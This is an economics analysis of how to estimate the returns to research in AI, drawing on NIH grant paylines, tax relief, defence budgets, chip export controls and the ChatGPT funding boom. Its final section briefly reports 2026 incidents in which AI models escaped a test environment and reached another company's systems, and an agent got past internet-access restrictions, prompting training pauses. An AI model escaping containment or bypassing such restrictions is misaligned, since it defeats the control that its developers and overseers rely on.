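Economists who study ordinary firms sometimes infer a firm's unobserved productivity from its investment. Olley and Pakes introduced this method in 1996 in a study of telecommunications equipment makers. Schrimpf describes it as a control function, a function of the available data that removes the bias once the analyst includes it in the regression.

Suppose two firms have the same amount of machinery, but one orders more new machines. If investment always rises with productivity, the firm with the larger order must be more productive. The analyst can therefore treat productivity as an unknown function of machinery and investment, both of which are in the data.

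The analyst first regresses output on labour and a flexible function of machinery and investment. This function absorbs the effect of productivity, so the labour coefficient no longer includes it. The function also absorbs the direct effect of machinery, which the analyst separates out in the second step. The firm ordered this year's machinery last year, before this year's unexpected changes in productivity, so the analyst chooses the machinery coefficient that makes those changes unrelated to the amount of machinery.

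In AI research, chips would take the place of machinery, and new orders for them would show how promising each laboratory considered its research. The method is attractive in principle because it uses the same judgments that bias an ordinary regression.

Its assumptions fit AI companies badly. They require investment to depend only on productivity and on things the analyst can observe, but orders for chips also depend on how easily a company can raise money. Anthropic's share sale, for example, let it place larger orders even if its research had become no more promising. Investment must also rise whenever productivity rises. If ψ is negative, laboratories instead order more chips when progress is hard. If they order more in both very good and very bad years, the analyst cannot tell from the size of an order which kind of year it was.

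The method also assumes that future productivity depends only on current productivity and chance. In AI, a laboratory's own research or a rival's published discovery can open up new opportunities. The timing assumption is somewhat more plausible, since laboratories order most chips well in advance. But they can quickly move chips from serving customers to research when a project looks promising.

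Later versions of the method relax some of these conditions. Levinsohn and Petrin (2003) used firms' purchases of other inputs instead of investment. Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015) changed how the method estimates the labour coefficient, because a firm's hiring may depend on its machinery and productivity. Schrimpf describes a related difficulty. If firms can adjust all their inputs freely and face the same prices, staff and machinery move together, and no regression can separate their effects. If they don't move together, something unobserved must differ between firms, which could break the link between investment and productivity.

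Dynamic panel methods are another option, and they require no assumptions about investment. They assume that a fixed fraction of each year's productivity carries over to the next, subtract that part, and use earlier inputs as instruments. They also allow for permanent differences between firms. According to Schrimpf, the results can be imprecise, and the subtraction makes data errors more damaging.

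A handful of AI companies would provide too little data for any of these methods. Whitfill and Wu's dataset, the obvious starting point, has only 27 observations. A simple quadratic function of chips and investment has six coefficients, and Olley and Pakes let the function change each year, so 11 years would require 66 coefficients, more than twice the number of observations. Keeping the function constant would avoid this problem, but it would require assuming that a given order for chips meant the same thing in 2014 as in 2024. There is also no reliable yearly figure for each laboratory's algorithmic efficiency.

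The surviving companies are also an unrepresentative sample. Firms with low productivity tend to close, but those with more capital can survive poor results for longer. The surviving firms with a lot of capital therefore include some weak ones, while those with little capital are mostly strong, which makes capital look less productive than it is. A dataset of today's leading laboratories would have the same bias if well-funded companies survived disappointing research that would have forced smaller ones to close.

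Data on individual projects would be much more useful. A large laboratory may run hundreds of research projects in a year, which would solve the problem of small samples. If it kept the results of the small experiments that managers saw before deciding how much compute to give each project, an analyst could control for those results. The analyst could then estimate the effect of extra compute by comparing projects that looked equally promising but received different amounts, as long as the managers had no other reason to favour one over another.

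## Natural experiments on research funding outside AI

Medical research has project records of roughly this kind. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, scores grant applications before deciding which to fund, and keeps the scores. Analysts can therefore find research areas that looked equally promising to expert reviewers but received different amounts of money.

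### Grants near the NIH cut-off

Committees of scientists, each covering a field such as cell signalling, rank the applications they receive. An institute responsible for a disease, such as the National Cancer Institute, then collects the relevant applications from all the committees and funds them in order of rank until its budget runs out. NIH calls this cut-off the payline. Because the order depends on each application's rank within its own committee, a good application can miss the payline if its committee received even better ones.

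Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, built an instrument from this rule. They looked at the 25 applications on either side of each institute's payline, where success is close to random. Suppose five cell-signalling applications for $2 million each fall within this range. If each has even odds, the area's expected funding is $5 million. If two succeed, the area receives $4 million, a windfall of minus $1 million. If three succeed, it receives $6 million, a windfall of plus $1 million. The windfall changes how much research takes place but should be unrelated to how promising the area is. To make this more believable, Azoulay and colleagues also adjusted for the scores and the number of applications near the payline.

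Their data covered 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005, which they grouped into 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific field and year. They counted company patents up to 2012 in two ways. The first count included only patents that cited NIH-funded research. Some of those patents might have existed anyway, because a company might have paid for the same research itself. The second count included all company patents in the same area of research, whoever had paid for the work, so it would not rise if NIH money merely replaced private money.

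In an ordinary regression, an extra $10 million was associated with 2.4 more patents citing NIH-funded research and 3.6 more patents in the area as a whole. Using the windfall as an instrument lowered these figures to 2.3 and 2.7. We would expect this drop if funding goes to areas that already look promising. After the success of the cancer drug Gleevec, for example, both NIH reviewers and drug companies may have become more interested in cell signalling, which would have increased patents even without more NIH money.

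But the fall from 3.6 to 2.7 may be due to chance, since it is smaller than the second figure's standard error of 1.4. Azoulay and colleagues also offer an explanation other than bias. A windfall surprises scientists who have already written their applications. When scientists know about extra funding in advance, some may move into the area, which could produce more patents for the same money.

The ordinary regression already compared each research area with its own past and adjusted for changes affecting a whole disease. A cruder version that adjusted only for the year gave 4.5 patents. About half of the drop from 4.5 to 2.7 therefore came from better comparisons rather than from the instrument.

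Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the windfalls were random. If enthusiasm for a topic had caused them, an area with a windfall one year would probably have received extra money the next year too, but the researchers found no such pattern. Among applications that narrowly won funding, a better rank did not predict more publications or patents.

At the average level of funding, 2.7 patents per $10 million means that 1 percent more money produced about 0.44 percent more patents. This is an estimate of λ if we treat patent counts as a measure of how fast a field is advancing. Even with more than 150,000 grants, its 95 percent interval runs from about zero to 0.9.

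In an earlier study, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used the payline to compare individual scientists. They found that a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over five years, an increase of about 7 percent. They suggest that many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. If so, the payline changed who paid for the research more than how much was done, and comparing the extra publications with the full value of the grant would understate how productive the research was.

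### Tax relief for companies

Governments also subsidise research through the tax system, usually without judging individual projects. A company can therefore receive more support without having better ideas, which makes tax rules attractive as instruments.

British tax relief for research and development was more generous for small and medium-sized companies. According to Dworin, writing for the American innovation-policy organisation SSTI, the size limit had been €43 million in assets, and the government doubled it in 2008. In *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) compared companies just below the new limit with companies just above it. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, works if companies on the two sides are otherwise alike. They used assets from before the reform, so no company could have reduced its reported assets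 to qualify.

Early results showed that research spending roughly doubled just below the limit and patents rose by about 60 percent. On a logarithmic scale, patents rose about 0.7 percent for each percent of extra research. In the published version, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found effects on patents that lasted up to seven years, even after adjusting for patent quality. At the 5 percent level, they also ruled out an increase in patenting of less than 2 percent for a 1 percent fall in the after-tax cost of research.

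These effects are very large, and they came mainly from companies that had trouble raising money. Such a company may have several good projects it can't afford, so a subsidy lets it start one, whereas a company with plenty of cash has probably started its good projects already.

An instrument that affects only some companies can give a higher estimate than an ordinary regression, even where reverse causality pushes the regression's estimate up. Suppose λ is 0.7 for companies short of money and 0.3 for the rest, and each group makes up half of the sample, so the average is 0.5. If reverse causality adds 0.1, an ordinary regression gives 0.6. An instrument that affects only the companies short of money gives 0.7, which is correct for them but further from the average than the biased 0.6.

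Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also found that tax relief increased innovation at other companies working on similar technologies. If companies just above the limit benefited too, comparing them with companies just below it understates the relief's effect. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured such benefits for American companies, using changes in federal and state tax incentives to isolate cause and effect. They estimated that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it. An estimate based on each company's own results may therefore miss at least half of the value of its research.

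In a more recent study, *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used tax credits less convincingly. They examined American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, with more than 670,000 yearly observations of individual factories and other sites. In an ordinary regression, 1 percent more research spending was associated with productivity 0.010 percent higher the next year in the period to 1991, and 0.019 percent higher in the period from 2008. They got the same two figures when they replaced actual research spending with the amount they predicted from tax credits, and concluded that reverse causality may not be a serious concern.

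But their prediction also includes each company's own average level of research. A company that always spends heavily has high predicted spending whatever its tax credit, and the final regression compares it with others in its industry. If well-managed companies do more research and are also more productive for other reasons, both estimates are too high by a similar amount, so it is not surprising that they agree. The size of the credit also depends partly on the company's earlier research, so it is partly within the company's control.

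Ando and colleagues also ran a regression that compared each site only with its own past. Compared with an otherwise similar regression without this restriction, the estimates fell from 0.009 to 0.001 for the first period and from 0.023 to 0.010 for the last. Permanent differences between companies may explain much of the fall, although the restriction also removes useful variation in research spending.

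### Defence budgets

Military research budgets often change because of wars and foreign threats, which have little to do with how productive an industry's research is. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used these changes to study whether government research replaces private research or adds to it. Their data covered industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual companies in France.

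A government may still choose which industries receive the money, so the study used predicted changes in defence research as its instrument. A change in the national defence research budget affects some industries much more than others. If aerospace usually receives 30 percent of a country's defence research money and textiles 1 percent, an extra $1 billion would be expected to bring $300 million to aerospace and $10 million to textiles, whatever the prospects of either industry that year.

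Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by 5 to 6 percent. The extra private research also raised productivity. For American states, estimates of the effect on private research are systematically higher with a similar instrument than with ordinary regressions. One explanation is that governments tend to support places and industries where private research is weak. This corresponds to a negative ψ and would make ordinary estimates too low.

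The exclusion restriction is harder to defend here than for the NIH payline. A country that expects a war buys more aircraft as well as more aircraft research. Manufacturers may then spend more on research because they expect larger sales, even if the government's research contracts have no effect on their spending. An analyst has to separate the two effects, for example by adjusting for military purchases.

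### Research follows the market

Expected sales appear to have a strong effect on research. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, studied this with American data on new drugs from 1970 to 2000. The large baby-boom generation reached middle age during this period, so the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew relative to the market for those that younger people take. Advances in drug research did not cause the baby boom, so the age of the population is a believable source of variation in market size.

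Acemoglu and Linn (2004) estimated that a 1 percent larger potential market led to 4 to 6 percent more new drugs, which is implausibly large as a general rule. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used newer methods and data from several countries and put the increase at only 0.23 percent. Both studies found that larger markets lead to more new drugs, and they differ mainly on how many.

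The drug studies show that companies respond to expected sales even when the change in sales is unrelated to earlier progress, though this response to market size isn't φ itself.

The effect of market size on the number of new drugs depends on both how much research a larger market attracts and how many drugs that research produces. If a 1 percent larger market attracted 0.5 percent more research, and each additional 1 percent of research produced 0.46 percent more drugs (λ = 0.46), the number of new drugs would rise by 0.23 percent. The number would rise by the same amount if research increased by 1 percent and λ were 0.23. With reliable figures on research effort for each type of drug, an analyst could use population ageing as an instrument to estimate λ directly.

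A study of medical funding has to account for market size, because a disease that affects more people each year may attract both more NIH money and more company research. Azoulay and colleagues removed this influence by comparing different fields of research on the same disease in the same year.

### Whether corrected estimates are higher or lower

The NIH and manufacturing studies report both kinds of estimate on the same data. Standard errors are in brackets where available.

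| Outcome | Ordinary regression | With instrument or predicted spending |
|---|---|---|
| Patents citing NIH-funded research, per $10 million | 2.4 (0.6) | 2.3 (1.2) |
| All company patents in the research area, per $10 million | 3.6 (0.8) | 2.7 (1.4) |
| Percent rise in productivity per 1 percent more research, 1977–1991 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Percent rise in productivity per 1 percent more research, 2008–2018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

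None of these comparisons shows a clear correction, and the manufacturing figures are not a real test. The defence and NIH results point in opposite directions. Analysts therefore have no standard adjustment to apply to other fields.

Similar estimates do not rule out reverse causality, because errors in measuring research effort can hide it. This happened in the earlier example, where the ordinary estimate was 0.44 and the true λ was 0.4.

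The details of each setting help explain why an instrumental estimate differs from the ordinary one. NIH has exact records of its grants, so random error in the spending figures is unlikely to have biased the ordinary estimate. Such errors are more likely in surveys of company research, where managers have to decide what counts as research, and an instrument may raise the estimate simply by removing the effect of these errors. In the British case, the obvious reason for a high estimate is the type of company that responded to the tax incentive. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues checked this by comparing companies that were short of money with companies that were not.

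The reviewers' behaviour may also explain why the NIH correction is small. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that NIH may be unable to predict which areas will produce more patents. It also can't easily favour a fashionable field, because an institute that wanted to fund the 20th-best application on cell signalling would first have to fund higher-ranked applications from every other field. These rules keep ψ low. Private companies don't have this restriction, so we can infer little from the small NIH correction about how large the bias would be for company research.

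### Higher wages and displaced researchers

When a government suddenly spends more on research, some of the money can go to higher wages instead of more research, because scientists take years to train and employers compete for those already available. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that federal research spending had raised scientists' pay considerably. He calculated that studies which ignored this had overstated the effect of government policy on the amount of research by 30 to 50 percent.

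When higher research spending raises wages, an analyst who measures research input by spending will overestimate how much research a subsidy creates and underestimate λ. Suppose 10 percent more spending buys only 7 percent more research, and the true λ is 0.4. Progress then speeds up by about 2.7 percent, and the analyst would estimate λ at about 0.28 because some of the money went on higher pay.

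If one area of cancer research receives an unexpected $1 million, its labs can hire from other areas at the going wage, but if every area receives a large increase at once, wages have to rise. A small experiment cannot detect that rise. The estimates from NIH windfalls therefore apply to small shifts of money between areas, and they probably overstate what the same percentage increase would achieve across all of medicine, at least until universities train more scientists.

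Defence budgets are large enough to affect wages across an industry. In a 2019 version of their study, Moretti and colleagues concluded from data on pay and employment that the additional private spending paid for more research staff and did not merely raise labour costs. They stated this more cautiously in a 2021 revision.

Hiring from competitors can also distort a comparison between companies. If ten researchers leave companies just above a tax threshold for similar, subsidized companies just below it, the gap between the two groups grows by 20 researchers although the total has not changed. This makes the subsidy look more effective than it is. The spread of ideas to companies above the threshold has the opposite effect, and a comparison across the threshold measures only the two effects combined.

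### Why these designs do not measure β or r

An estimate of r also requires β, which none of these studies provides. If λ were 0.44, as the NIH results suggest, r would be about 1.5 with a β of 0.3 and 0.44 with a β of 1. Even a reliable estimate of λ from a natural experiment therefore would not settle whether r exceeds 1.

The adjustments that make the studies credible also remove much of the evidence on β. Azoulay and colleagues control for any change that affects all research on a disease in a given year, and for a separate trend in each scientific field, which protects the estimate against shifts in opportunity. But if cancer research as a whole became harder because scientists had already found the easy treatments, the same adjustments would remove that effect too.

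Patents and sales are also imperfect measures of progress. In the NIH data, only about 2 percent of company patents were linked to drugs that had reached late-stage trials or the market. Ando and colleagues measured a company's productivity from its revenue, so measured productivity can rise because customers abandon a rival's product. Assuming that research loses 15 percent of its value each year, they estimate that the yearly return on a company's research rose from 8.8 percent in their first period to 23.5 percent in their last. They take this as evidence against the claim by Bloom, Jones and colleagues that ideas are getting harder to find.

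Their explanation for the higher returns is consistent with both findings. They think companies now make one another's technology obsolete more quickly, so each company can gain more from its research, but the gains don't last as long. The economy as a whole may then need ever more research to keep productivity growing at the same rate. We therefore can't use the effect of research on one company's revenue to measure how much harder the next advance will be for everyone.

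To measure β, an analyst would need an event that put one field ahead of another for reasons unrelated to its prospects, and could then compare how fast the two advanced with equal research input. The British reform lasted long enough to put some companies ahead of others in this way, but companies can learn from one another's patents. In the NIH data, half of the patents from research on one disease were for a different disease. When knowledge spreads this easily, extra funding for one group raises the starting point of both, leaving little difference in A from which to estimate β.

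## Possible natural experiments in AI

Since 2022, several events have abruptly changed the chips, money or staff available to AI laboratories. We can judge each one as a natural experiment by asking four questions. Did it noticeably change research input? Was its timing unrelated to how promising the research was? Could it have changed measured progress other than through research input? Do data exist on both input and progress?

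### Export controls and China's supply of chips

On October 7, 2022, the US government stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their most powerful AI chips to China. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024. This appears close to an ideal natural experiment, because a foreign government, for national security reasons, took away an input that Chinese laboratories badly needed.

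The controls probably reduced China's supply of chips, but it is hard to tell by how much. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, found that the controls lowered American chip exports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen. China's stock of chips can grow quickly even while its share falls. If the world's stock grows 3.3-fold in a year and China's share falls by a fifth, China's stock grows about 2.6-fold. Estimates of China's share also vary. In the dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues, which counts supercomputers by location and covers only part of the world's capacity, China had about 15 percent.

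Chinese companies could still legally buy weaker Nvidia chips, such as the H800 and H20, that stayed within the limits in force when Nvidia introduced them. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, about one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s, while the Chinese company Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B AI chips.

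Chinese companies also got around the chip restrictions. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes companies that bought restricted chips through subsidiaries or on illegal markets, or rented time on them from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. For 2024 alone, the think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the training compute China acquired, with a median of 10 percent. Customs records also suggest large hidden flows. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

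This uncertainty matters because an instrumental-variable estimate divides the change in progress by the change in input. Suppose a laboratory's research input is entirely compute and λ is 0.4. The controls alone would have halved its compute, but smuggled chips limited the fall to 20 percent. The growth rate of A would then drop by about 8.5 percent. An analyst who didn't know about the smuggling would attribute that drop to a halving of compute and estimate λ at 0.13.

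Stockpiling also makes the date of the change uncertain. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* notes that the government disclosed part of the policy on September 1, five weeks before announcing the full controls. Gupta and colleagues report that Chinese companies bought more chips whenever they expected new restrictions. A company that bought two years' supply in September 2022 would have had more research compute in the first year of the controls than if there had been no controls.

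The later rules were also timed partly in response to Chinese progress. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* says the Commerce Department restricted the H20 in response to the model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. If the technique behind that model keeps progress easy for another year, an analyst will see faster progress after the restriction and may mistakenly conclude that the restriction caused it.

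Decisions to relax the rules may be less closely tied to research. The government told Nvidia in July 2025 that it would license H20 sales again, shortly after Nvidia's chief executive met President Trump. In December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the more powerful H200. The think tank IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, or about four times the computing power that China's own factories could supply in 2026. An analyst would need shipment data, because permitted exports may not all take place. A tool that Epoch AI launched in October 2026 should help, since it uses customs records to estimate each country's share of chip imports.

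### When scarcity redirects research

Even with perfect data on chips, the exclusion restriction would be hard to justify. A laboratory that runs short of chips has a stronger reason to look for algorithms that need fewer of them. Its researchers may switch from video generation or very large models to efficiency, which is what A measures. The controls then affect A by changing what people work on as well as how much research they can do.

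Suppose the controls cut a laboratory's research input by 30 percent. With a λ of 0.4, the cut alone would lower the growth rate of A by about 13 percent. If the shift toward efficiency raised the growth rate by 25 percent, the net increase would be about 8 percent. Dividing this increase by the fall in input, with both measured in logs, gives an estimated λ of −0.23, so research would appear to slow progress.

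The analyst could instead count only efficiency research. But the controls might then have increased research input, because the laboratory moved people into that work while it lost chips. The analyst cannot separate the effects of staff and compute using a single event that increases one and reduces the other.

An earlier set of controls did increase research. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 2007 American rule that restricted sales to China of products with both civilian and military uses. The US government had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported products still on the list with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. This method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in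 the affected group.

Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 percent of their earlier average. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent, their patent applications by 41.3 percent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 percent. Patent applications rose for both restricted and other technologies. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their applications in related technologies.

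If we treated the rule as an instrument for research spending, these figures would imply that patents rose by about 0.87 percent for each percent of extra research. That is not a reliable estimate of λ, because a firm that has to replace an imported part has reasons to patent besides a bigger research budget. Another problem is that the government chose the 18 dropped products after considering their military value, how much of them American firms exported and whether other countries sold them, so firms that used them may have faced different prospects anyway. The study is still good evidence that restricting one input can increase research spending, but its results may not carry over to AI, where chips are research equipment as well as part of the product.

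DeepSeek is the usual example of this response in AI. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* describes efficient training methods in China as a direct result of the controls. But any company that pays for chips has a reason to save compute. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen traces some of DeepSeek's methods to its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, which already had experience getting more out of its computers. DeepSeek might therefore have done much of the same work without the controls.

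The size of the gain isn't conclusive either. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) cites a long-run trend in which the compute needed halves about every eight months. At that pace, a tenfold saving like V3's takes a little over two years. V3 came out only months after Meta's Llama 3 405B, so it looks well ahead of the trend, unless Meta's model was less efficient than others of its time. DeepSeek is also only one company, and people study it because it succeeded. A fair comparison would include any laboratories that gave up for lack of chips.

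Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a model trained on H20s, illustrates another difficulty. According to Gupta and colleagues, Tencent got more out of its chips with methods such as a shorter number format from Google and a software library from Microsoft. A Chinese company that adopts such methods under pressure becomes more efficient without discovering anything. The gain would count as a return to its own research, although American companies had paid for much of the work.

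The controls may also have hardly affected research on algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of work.

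Barnett's count covers only the published experiments behind successful ideas. A laboratory that tries 20 ideas to find one that works needs roughly 20 times the compute, and halving its chips halves the number of ideas it can try. Among improvements that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett calculates that by 2028 the typical one could need about 1,000 H100s. He acknowledges that his data come from years when the leading laboratories had abundant compute.

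### Comparing China with the United States

Several studies have looked for an effect of the controls on Chinese AI. According to the abstract of *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference paper from April 2026, successive restrictions on Nvidia chips were followed by gains on AI benchmarks. Benchmark scores rose almost everywhere in those years, so without a comparison group these gains are weak evidence of an effect. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) does use comparison firms, but it measures financial performance. Such data could show whether the controls reduced the money available for research, but not what the research achieved.

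Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, come closer to measuring research. They studied three American export-control rules and the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip making. Their first outcome was the number of forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that someone makes to use or change it. After these four policy events, weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project in the group associated with China and by 0.012 in the American group, a difference of 0.131.

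Jin and colleagues did not know where each programmer lived, so they assigned forks made in hours 0 to 17 of the day to China and the rest to the United States. If these hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. The Chinese group also covers 18 of the 24 hours, so a worldwide rise in interest would tend to add more forks to it than to the American group.

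The dates also make the results harder to interpret. The comparison week for the October 2022 controls came about a month after the partial disclosure of September 1. The five weeks after the rule of December 2, 2024 include the release of DeepSeek-V3 late that month, which gave programmers an obvious reason to copy Chinese projects. Jin and colleagues also compared these projects with ones unrelated to language models, which accounts for a general rise in Chinese programming but not for a rise in enthusiasm for Chinese language models. Forks also measure the use of software, and a person can copy a model without doing any research.

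Their second outcome was the number of papers on topics such as model compression and cheaper training, which rose in China relative to the United States after the third quarter of 2022. This fits the idea that scarcity redirects research, but the measure is a difference between two counts. If China published 300 such papers in the first quarter and the United States 200, and both then doubled their output on every topic, the measure would rise by 100 although neither country had changed its emphasis. The share of each country's AI papers on these topics would be a better test. The data also begin in 2022, too late to show whether the shift was already under way.

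ChatGPT complicates any comparison of China and the United States, because OpenAI released it less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls. OpenAI did not offer it in China, and the boom that followed may have raised research input much more in the United States than in China. China's relative decline in compute would then partly reflect American investment. Developers in the two countries also learn from each other. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American developers adopted the main open models at similar rates just after release. If the controls led DeepSeek to find better methods and American laboratories copied them, progress would have risen in both countries, and a comparison between them would not show this effect.

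Data on papers raise doubts about how badly the controls affected academics. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) collected data on the computing hardware that researchers reported in papers at leading conferences on language technology. Of the papers involving China, 30.4 percent were in the top 20 percent for hardware in their year, the highest share of any country. Groups that used restricted chips may not have reported them, which would make the true share higher. The figure does not show how much hardware these researchers would have had without the controls, but the same data could be used to compare papers from before and after October 2022.

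Paper counts can also change for reasons unrelated to research. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, published a handbook indicating that institutions under American sanctions could not take part. Such a ban would reduce the number of Chinese papers at the conference even if the same people did the same work.

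A better design would compare Chinese companies with one another. The equation would be

log(growth rate of A) = company effect + year effect − β log A + λ log I + u

The company effect removes permanent differences between companies, and the year effect removes anything that affected all of them equally, including much of the excitement about ChatGPT. The instrument would be the share of each company's computing before September 2022 that depended on chips that were later restricted, set to zero for the period before the controls began. A company that already used Huawei's chips would lose less than one that relied on Nvidia's.

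This would not solve the problem of redirected research, since the companies that lost the most chips would also have the strongest reason to work on efficiency. Recording what each research team worked on and measuring progress in other areas too would help. Nobody has published such data, or even a yearly figure for each Chinese company's efficiency. DeepSeek's V3 paper reports 2,788,000 hours on H800 chips, but that covers only the model's training, not the experiments that led to it.

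### Shortages of chips, memory and power

American laboratories also face limits on computing. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes material shortages of AI chips and the memory chips used with them, and attributes these shortages to the development of frontier AI models. Like high chip prices, shortages with this cause make a poor instrument because they are most likely when research looks promising.

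A shortage caused by something outside AI, such as a fire at a memory factory, would be more useful. An analyst could then compare laboratories by the suppliers they had used beforehand, much as Moretti and colleagues compared industries by their usual share of defence money. To work as an instrument, the shortage would have to be large enough to detect despite rapid growth in supply. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than in 2023.

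Limits on power and land affect future capacity more than current research. Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main constraint on the growth of AI supercomputers. On past trends, the largest system would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors. When a grid operator delays a connection, the laboratory keeps its existing chips. Its research compute falls below plan only from the date the new site was due to open, and by then the laboratory may have found another site.

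Texas paused data-centre approvals in August 2026. The timing had little to do with whether any particular laboratory was about to make a discovery, which is an advantage for a natural experiment. However, a site waiting for approval in August could not have supplied chips for experiments that autumn, even without the pause. An analyst could instead measure the share of each laboratory's planned capacity that was waiting for approval in Texas in July, and use it to predict research compute two or three years later.

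Companies can also protect research from a delay. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips, expects 20,000 more at a new site, and plans to use 40 percent of the total, or 48,000, for research. If the site is late, the laboratory can still give research 48,000 chips by cutting the number for customers from 72,000 to 52,000. The delay would then reduce revenue but not research input. An analyst who assumed that research kept its 40 percent share would think that input had fallen by a sixth with no effect on progress, and would estimate λ at zero.

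### ChatGPT as a funding shock

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the response surprised even people in the industry. Of the possible natural experiments, this release is by far the most likely to have changed research input. Investment in AI companies rose sharply, and sales of AI chips surged in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

But investors were reacting to a capability gain. Rival laboratories also learned from ChatGPT that fine-tuning a language model on human feedback could make it far more useful, so they had a better idea of which research to pursue just as research input rose. If input doubled and progress at any given level of input also became 20 percent faster, a true λ of 0.4 would be estimated as 0.66.

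Part of the surprise was about demand, though. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on a model that it finished training earlier in 2022, and investors mainly learned in December how many people wanted to use it. The surprise about demand resembles the growth of the drug market as the baby boomers aged, which changed the value of research to companies without making the research easier.

To isolate the effect of investment on progress, an analyst could look at areas of AI where funding rose because investors were excited about AI in general. Consider two start-ups that use machine learning to forecast the weather. Both last raised money in 2021, one with enough to last until October 2022 and the other until February 2023. The second had to raise money during the boom that followed ChatGPT's release and probably got better terms. Both companies had set their schedules long before that release, so the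 date when each company's money was due to run out could serve as an instrument for its research budget.

The exclusion restriction might still fail, because the second start-up could use ChatGPT to help write code before spending any of the new money. The first could do the same, so comparing the two over the same later months would remove most of this difference. A more serious difficulty is that a company with plenty of money might spend it on sales rather than research. The analyst would need figures on research staff and compute as well as forecast accuracy, from perhaps hundreds of small private companies.

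### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training. The first pauses followed an incident in July, when several of OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run of this kind until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

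OpenAI's next pause was broader. On September 20 an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. It has since released GPT-6.2, but we can't infer from the release when training resumed, because OpenAI may have trained much of that model before the pause.

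The models' behaviour triggered these decisions, so the timing of the decisions is tied to capability. A laboratory is most likely to need a pause when its models have just become much better at navigating computer systems, and the techniques behind that improvement may still be producing easy gains. Suppose a pause cuts research input by 20 percent in a period when progress is 5 percent easier than usual. If λ is 0.4, the growth rate of A would fall by about 4 percent instead of 8.5 percent, and the estimated λ would be 0.18.

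It is also unclear how far research input fell. Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's first one covered only certain kinds of training, so staff and chips could move to other projects. Some researchers presumably worked on safeguards, which may have no effect on efficiency. The pauses were short. If efficiency triples each year, it rises by about 4 percent in two weeks, so a two-week pause that halved the pace of progress would leave A about 2 percent lower. Published estimates of efficiency are not nearly precise enough to detect that difference. The laboratories could learn more by comparing the later progress of projects that had to stop with that of similar projects that continued.

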